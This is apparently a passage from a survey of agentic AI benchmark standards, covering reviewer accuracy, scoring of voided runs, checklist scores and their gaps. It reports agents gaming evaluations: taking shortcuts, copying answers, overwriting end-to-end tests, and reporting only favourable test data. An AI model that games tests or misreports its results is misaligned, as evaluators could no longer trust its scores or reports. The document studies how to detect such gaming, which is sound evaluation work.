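Models used as reviewers tend to flag too many tasks as faulty. For their audit of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the policy, the answer key and the transcript of a failed run. The models had to check first whether the agent had obeyed the policy and then whether it had done what the customer wanted. They could attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent had done both and an error in the task was the best explanation.

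GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had judged faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. By the researchers' judgement, about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were therefore wrong. Amazon's auditors missed more of the faulty tasks (five) but raised only four alarms that the researchers rejected. The models' detection rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers began their manual check with a list that models had produced.

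False alarms are a bigger problem when the fault is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 passes came from shortcuts, and a scanner catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of honest passes. It will flag 9 shortcuts and about 50 honest passes, so roughly 85% of its flags will be wrong. An evaluator who voided every flagged pass would distort the score more than the shortcuts did. If people check the flags, as at CAISI, they have to read only about 60 transcripts instead of 1,000.

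For the same reason, a random validation sample of 100 of those passes would contain only about one shortcut, too few to show how many the scanner misses. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise sampling from every category the scanner assigns, including runs it did not flag, and ideally having people label the sampled runs without seeing the scanner's output. The evaluator should repeat the validation after switching to another model.

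Even careful validation can leave room for doubt. Luo and colleagues had two of the paper's authors label 39 passes. The two agreed on the exact category in 31 cases, and the automatic reviewers matched all 31, but these were the cases people found easy to agree on. On the simpler question of whether a pass was earned, the two authors agreed on 34 of the 39, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. Almost all passes fell into one category, which lowers kappa but also means the sample had few examples of the other.

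### Is the scoring still fully automated?

Black and colleagues ban manual grading but require a manual check of the trial run's logs. The two rules are compatible if people read the logs to find faults in the evaluation and leave the verdicts to the scorer. Once a reviewer changes a verdict, the final score depends on human judgement and scoring is no longer fully automated. Replacing the reviewer with a model keeps the process automatic, but that model is then a grader and needs validation like any other.

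An evaluator can avoid the conflict by repairing the task or scorer, giving the evaluation a new version number and rerunning every agent. The new score comes entirely from the program. If a rerun is too expensive, the evaluator can publish the original score as the primary one, with the review results beside it. Luo and colleagues suggest reporting the share of passes that were unearned, which they call the integrity gap. A pass rate of 60% with an integrity gap of 10% means that 54% of runs ended in an earned pass.

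The choice of which transcripts to review also affects the score, because reviewers who check only passes can only lower it and those who check only fails can only raise it. Checking one company's model more closely than another's would bias the comparison, even if each correction were right.

Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections to relying on transcripts. One is that builders should make better benchmarks instead. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, which the history of SWE-bench and τ-bench supports. Another is that review is expensive and has the same problems as the grading it checks. They answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is easier than doing the task, and costs less than running many more samples. This is probably true of obvious shortcuts, but less so of judging whether a task was ambiguous, where even the human audits of τ-bench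 disagreed on nine of 50 tasks.

Whether a success by an unexpected method counts depends on whether the method would also work in the situation that the test is meant to predict. An attacker who breaks into a network by a route that the builder hadn't planned has still broken in. But an agent that passes a programming test by finding a stored answer won't find one when a customer has a new bug. The objection that only outcomes matter is therefore right for some tests but not for others.

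### How to count voided runs

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, each on a different task. Reviewers find that 10 of the passes came from shortcuts and that 5 of the 40 failures were caused by faults in the environment. The pass rate then depends on how the evaluator treats these 15 runs.

| Treatment | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 60% |
| Count the 10 shortcut passes as fails and keep the 5 faulty fails | 50% |
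| Count the 10 as fails and drop the 5 | 52.6% |
| Drop all 15 | 58.8% |
| Repair the tasks and rerun all 15 | 50% to 65% |

Excluding shortcut passes from the score is the worst of these choices because it can reward taking shortcuts. An agent that solved 50 tasks honestly and used shortcuts on the other 50 would score 100%, since only the first 50 would be counted. Counting shortcut passes as fails removes that reward and suits a leaderboard, particularly if the prompt stated the rules. However, it may understate ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it.

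Luo and colleagues' repairs include an example of each. On one SWE-bench Pro task, agents passed honestly after the repair. On a task about reconstructing a robot's design, three models had originally passed by retrieving a description of the robot. After that source was blocked, only one of their nine new attempts succeeded. No fixed rule would have been right for both tasks, so rerunning is best where possible. For a test of dangerous abilities, an evaluator who can't rerun should at least report the range, which is 50% to 65% in the example.

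Failures caused by the environment contain little information about the agent, so it is reasonable to drop them if the agent didn't cause the fault. If the task itself is broken, the evaluator should drop it for every agent, including those that passed. Otherwise the agents' scores come from different sets of tasks.

Sometimes there is no reliable way to tell which of an agent's passes are valid. *TAU-bench Airline* reports that Princeton's leaderboard removed all the results of one τ-bench agent in December 2025 because the examples supplied with its harness included tasks from the test. Any of that agent's runs could have benefited from the leak.

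## Would the same benchmark satisfy every checklist?

One benchmark could satisfy all of these documents if its tasks have a clear pass or fail, but meeting one document's rules doesn't guarantee meeting another's. In the table, "allowed" means a document permits a practice but doesn't require or recommend it, "silent" means it has no rule, and "indirect" means a rule about something else may catch the problem.

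| Subject | UK standard | Inspect Evals (former rules) | METR's guide | International Network | Agentic Benchmark Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring | Required | Allowed | Recommended | Allowed | Allowed |
| Model grading | Allowed, for matching | Recommended, for natural language | Allowed | Allowed, with human checks | Allowed, with evidence |
| Pass/fail main score | Recommended | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Silent |
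| Solvability evidence | Required, per category | Required, by review | Required, for most tasks | Silent | Recommended, per task |
| Reference solution | Silent | Recommended | Recommended | Silent | Recommended |
| Isolation of answers | Silent | Indirect | Indirect | Recommended | Recommended |
| Transcript review | Required | Required | Silent | Recommended | Indirect |
| Reporting of known flaws | Silent | Required | Required | Recommended | Recommended |

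The table leaves out NIST AI 800-2, which is still a draft, and BetterBench, which covers AI benchmarks in general, not just agents.

The UK standard has no rule against leaving answers within an agent's reach. Black and colleagues do require a canary string, a unique marker in the evaluation's files that helps AISI detect whether those files have ended up in training data, but it doesn't stop an agent from opening an answer file left in its sandbox. METR wanted loopholes found and fixed before it used a task, whereas Inspect Evals' transcript analysis can catch copying only after a run.

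### A hypothetical benchmark of 40 tasks

Suppose a university group builds a benchmark of 40 tasks. Thirty are programming tasks, split evenly into three categories and scored by hidden tests. The fourth category has ten research questions that depend on a live website, and a model grader compares each answer with a reference text. Someone has completed one task in each category, but the group has written no reference solutions.

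This benchmark meets the UK rules on scoring and solvability. All scoring is automatic, the grader only matches answers, and each category has the required completed sample. Black and colleagues would require a test that the website loads and suggest using a static copy of the site. If a trial run on a frontier model shows no technical faults, AISI could accept the benchmark even though nobody has completed 36 of its tasks.

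METR wanted evidence for each task. Under its rules, the group could normally have claimed payment for at most the four completed tasks, and only if someone other than the author had completed them. At two hours a task, testing the other 36 would take 72 hours.

Under Inspect Evals' former rules, a reviewer could have approved all 40 tasks by tracing how an agent would complete each one, even if nobody had completed any of them. But the group would have had to supply a validity report and an analysis of the transcripts from each model it tested.

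AISI and METR had to accept or reject submissions, whereas the Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues gives a score and has no pass mark. On task validity, the group would miss three of the ten items, because the website can change (T.6), nobody has verified most tasks as solvable (T.8) and no automatic solver exists (T.9). It would score 70% if it met the other seven. If the group also ignored the website's rate limits and outages, it would miss T.2 and T.3 as well and score 50%.

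Four outcome validity items apply, two about the tests and two about the grader, although the grader handles only a quarter of the tasks. If the group checked its tests by hand but did not measure their coverage, the grader's accuracy or the grader's resistance to manipulation, its outcome score is 25%. Dropping the ten research questions would raise that score to 50% and the task score from 70% to 80%, even with the 30 programming tasks unchanged.

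The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for people who use benchmarks, so its answer depends on what they want to find out. The live website matters little to someone comparing two models in the same week, since both get much the same pages, but it matters a lot to someone tracking progress over a year. Either user should check the grader against human judgements, and could switch off internet access for the programming tasks. NIST's draft also starts from the evaluator's objectives, so an evaluator following it might use the benchmark for one purpose and reject it for another. BetterBench would give the builders another quality score.

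The group could satisfy all the documents by writing a reference solution for every task, having skilled outsiders complete the 36 untested tasks, replacing the website with a static copy, and having people grade a sample of the research answers. None of these steps conflicts with any of the documents.

Some other benchmarks can't satisfy every document, however much work goes into them. AISI would refuse a benchmark that only people can grade. A benchmark that measures how much faster a program runs can't follow both the UK advice and Inspect Evals' rule on the main score.

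### How real benchmarks scored

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues applied BetterBench's 46 practices to 24 AI benchmarks. They found that most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance and had results that were hard to replicate.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agentic benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had limits in their reporting. Replication had become easier, at least in principle, because nine of the ten had released their evaluation software, but only MLE-bench reported statistical uncertainty.

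Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the checklist's website, publish a score out of 100 for each part and an overall score, which is the average of the three. These are eight of the ten results, with the size of any error that the researchers measured:

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting | Overall | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
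| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 | None reported |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 | None reported |
| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 | A do-nothing agent passes 38% of airline tasks |
| OSWorld | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 | One agent's score up to 28 points too low on browser tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | 50 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 | An agent can score 100% without completing any job |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 | Scores about 2% too high |
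| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | 0 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 | Scores about 31 points too high |

The counts of seven, seven and ten include every benchmark that missed at least one item in the corresponding part of the checklist, however minor. MLE-bench is one of the seven with flaws in task validity because its prompt doesn't state the versions of tools such as Python. τ-bench isn't one of those seven. Zhu and colleagues use it in their introduction as the example of a benchmark that lacks task validity, but in their item-by-item assessment they record its do-nothing problem under outcome validity.

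### Unequal faults with equal weight

SWE-Lancer ranks just above SWE-bench Verified, although an agent could overwrite SWE-Lancer's end-to-end tests and get a perfect score. SWE-Lancer lost two task validity items for this flaw, or about 7 points out of 100 overall. It made up the difference on reporting, where it earned credit for keeping a private test set and for using those same end-to-end tests to guard against grader gaming.

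The weight of an outcome item also depends on how many outcome items apply to the benchmark. Only one applies to MLE-bench, so it is worth a third of the overall score. If the assessors had judged that agents could exploit MLE-bench's leaderboard measure, its score would have dropped from 94.1 to 60.8. Ten outcome items apply to WebArena, so each is worth 3.3 points.

A benchmark can also earn points because nobody has found its faults. Three of Cybench's nine reporting points were for discussing its flaws, measuring them and helping readers allow for them. It received those points because the assessors hadn't identified any flaws. CAISI later found a few runs in which agents had passed Cybench tasks by copying answers. The problem was very small, but it suggests that having no known flaws is a poor reason to give a benchmark full marks for reporting them.

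An admission rule like AISI's avoids some of this, because a good README can't make up for a missing log. A scored checklist could do the same by withholding the overall score from a benchmark that fails any of a few critical items, such as isolating the answers from the agent. The list of missed items is more useful to a builder than a total like 61.3, because it shows what to fix, such as test files that agents can reach.

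### Would two assessors agree?

Zhu and colleagues publish one verdict and one reason per item, and some of these contradict the rest of their paper. They criticise WebArena for using an unvalidated model grader, but give the benchmark the point for documented evidence of the grader's accuracy (O.c.1) because WebArena's paper evaluates the grader in an appendix. Without that point, WebArena's overall score would be 42.1, putting it last, below KernelBench. They also cite KernelBench for failing to clear old data, but credit it with clearing data between runs (T.4).

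The assessors gave SWE-bench Verified the point for verified tests (O.d.1), but their recorded reason was that the paper "does not mention any verification process". The point is defensible because OpenAI had engineers review the problems. Without it, the benchmark's overall score would fall from 60.3 to 43.6, the lowest of the ten.

Assessors can also apply the same item more or less strictly. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of office and personal errands across 35 simulated online services. They scored it and five similar benchmarks on all 43 checklist items. For most of the items on text matching, they looked for errors in released runs and scoring code, and failed a benchmark if they found any. On four of these items, they gave 20 fails out of 24 marks. Zhu and colleagues had credited WebArena with accepting equivalent wording because its tasks expect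 answers in a standard format. WebArena would probably have lost that point under the stricter approach, since the audit of 150 failed runs found that its text matching had rejected a correct list of books.

Yang and colleagues had to make several other choices about interpretation. They gave benchmarks credit for accepting alternative end states without requiring proof that the scorer accepted every valid one. They also counted security holes under T.10 but not ordinary scoring weaknesses. These choices are reasonable, but another team could choose differently and get different totals.

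Assessors can agree closely when they have precise instructions. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two people independently scored 11 benchmarks on eight dimensions, using a fixed rubric and quoting evidence for their scores. They agreed on 81 of 88 scores (92%), with a kappa of 0.85. Kappa ranged from 0.58 on the most disputed dimension to 1 on three others. When the same pair scored five more benchmarks, they disagreed only once, over whether one benchmark's explanations of its scores were meant for users or for researchers.

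That rubric covers different questions from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, so its kappa doesn't measure agreement on the checklist, but the same method could be used there. If two assessors had independently scored each benchmark and quoted their evidence, they would probably have caught the contradiction over WebArena's grader.

### When builders assess themselves

All ten assessments on the checklist's website come from the checklist's own team, though Zhu and colleagues invite others to contribute. Builders of newer benchmarks often publish their own assessments instead, in varying detail.

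Yang and colleagues provide the most detail. Their own benchmark came first, meeting 28 of 33 applicable items, followed by GAIA2 with 26 of 33 and AppWorld with 21 of 33. Toolathlon came last with 14 of 31. They failed their own benchmark on three text-matching items because some of its checks reject valid wording. They also failed it for having no human baseline, which they considered too expensive, and no plan for regular updates. The comparison still favours their benchmark because they could use the checklist while building it, whereas AppWorld dates from 2024, before the checklist existed.

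*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, reports that it "satisfies all relevant criteria in the checklist". It gives some evidence: its model grader matches human grades more consistently than a second person does, repeated runs vary little, and an agent that does nothing scores zero. It also keeps private tasks to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. But its developers decided which criteria were relevant, so the claim is hard to compare with a count such as 28 of 33.

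In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Agent4Sci, in which agents try to improve on the best published results for 20 scientific benchmarks. In their self-assessment, they discuss each part of the checklist in a few sentences but give no marks for individual items. The main gap they name is that no human researchers attempted the tasks under the same conditions.

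Their experiments are better evidence than the self-assessment. In a pilot, agents worked directly on the original scientific code and gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data. Zhong and colleagues then removed the test data from the agents' environment and had a separate agent run the final evaluation. Another agent inspected every run for misconduct and found none. To check the inspector, they had models from three companies review 40 of these runs and the five known cases from the pilot. All three models flagged the five known cases and none of the 40 runs.

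The self-assessment leaves out a problem described elsewhere in the same paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro often finished without saving a model that could be tested, and the researchers then reran the whole attempt until it did. It succeeded on the first attempt for 13 of the 20 benchmarks, and one took five attempts. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these reruns probably inflate Gemini's result. No checklist item specifically covers repeating failed attempts.

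### Does a high checklist score mean accurate results?

There is little evidence on whether benchmarks with higher checklist scores have smaller scoring errors. In the table of eight benchmarks, the checklist score is a poor guide to the size of the measured error. WebArena has the second-lowest overall score but one of the smallest errors, while τ-bench scores 20 points higher even though an agent that does nothing can pass some of its tasks. The comparison is rough because some of the errors reflect how ordinary agents behave and others show what an agent could gain by exploiting flaws. No one appears to have tested the question properly, by scoring a set of benchmarks on the checklist and then having people check random passes and fails from each.

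The best evidence that following the checklist helps comes from CVE-Bench, where Zhu and colleagues removed an overestimate of about a third by working through the items. But this is only one benchmark, and several of the same researchers had built it. Builders outside the team might find fewer problems, or might not know where to look.

In a second case, from Yang and colleagues, people reviewed 200 runs on the team's high-scoring benchmark. Correcting the model graders' errors changed the outcome of eight runs and lowered the success rate from 44% to 42%. The error is small, but that is hard to credit to the checklist, because the team had also made a comparison that no checklist item covers. Before the review, it looked for tasks on which its scoring code and a model grader disagreed, estimated that the code had wrongly rejected work in about 2% of runs, and repaired the checks responsible.

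A benchmark can also satisfy an item with a faulty analysis. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the reporting for BIRD, the database-query benchmark, as an example that meets all 13 reporting items. They adjusted the leaderboard using an outside check's finding that 11.65% of BIRD's reference queries were wrong. The top method's reported score of 74.9% became a range of 66.8% to 71.4%, and it could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th.

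Their adjustment assumes that reported passes and reported fails are equally likely to be wrong. It is more natural to assume that wrong reference queries are equally common among the tasks an agent gets right and those it gets wrong. If a wrong query always reverses the verdict, the false-reject and false-accept rates are both 0.1165, and the usual correction gives:

true rate = (0.749 − 0.1165) / (1 − 0.1165 − 0.1165) ≈ 0.82

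On this assumption, the top method's score should rise by about 8 points, not fall by 6. An agent's wrong answer will seldom match a wrong reference query, so false accepts should be rarer than assumed and the true rate slightly higher than this estimate. The rewritten report would get full marks for reporting, but its correction probably moves the scores in the wrong direction.

### What the 43 items leave out

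Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist may be incomplete, since they studied only benchmarks in use between January 2024 and March 2025. It has no item on simulated users, and τ-bench, which relies on them, scored 100 for task validity. But if τ-bench's simulated customer gives the agent wrong information, the agent may fail a task it could have done. According to Yang and colleagues, the τ²-bench team found errors in 40 to 47% of conversations with the simulator it had inherited from τ-bench.

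Yang and colleagues therefore drew up eleven requirements of their own, including validating the simulated user and separating an agent's failures from infrastructure failures. They also corrected faults in the harnesses they tested. Two harnesses, for example, gave the agent the real date instead of the date set in the task, which led one model to act on the wrong day. Their benchmark, which they designed to meet all eleven requirements, is the only one in their main comparison that does.

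Another gap is what happens after the assessment. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines AutoLab, a benchmark in which 24 tasks had shortcuts that could earn a score. Several agents completed such tasks without using the shortcuts, so a benchmark isn't necessarily secure just because no agent cheated in past runs. Most of the shortcuts (19 of 24) came from leftover data or faults in the scoring process. The paper recommends generating new secret test inputs for every measured run, and auditing the benchmark again whenever its task environment, scorer, harness or scoring rule changes. By that standard, a checklist score applies only to the version the assessors examined.

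A sound benchmark may also test the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes between whether a benchmark covers the full range of the ability in its name and whether its scores predict performance in real use. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has an item on stating how the tasks relate to the ability (R.5), but none on checking that scores predict anything outside the benchmark.

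Coverage can be poor across a whole field even if each benchmark is well made. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Even if all these benchmarks satisfied every checklist, a government could not use them to find out whether a model can copy itself to a new server.
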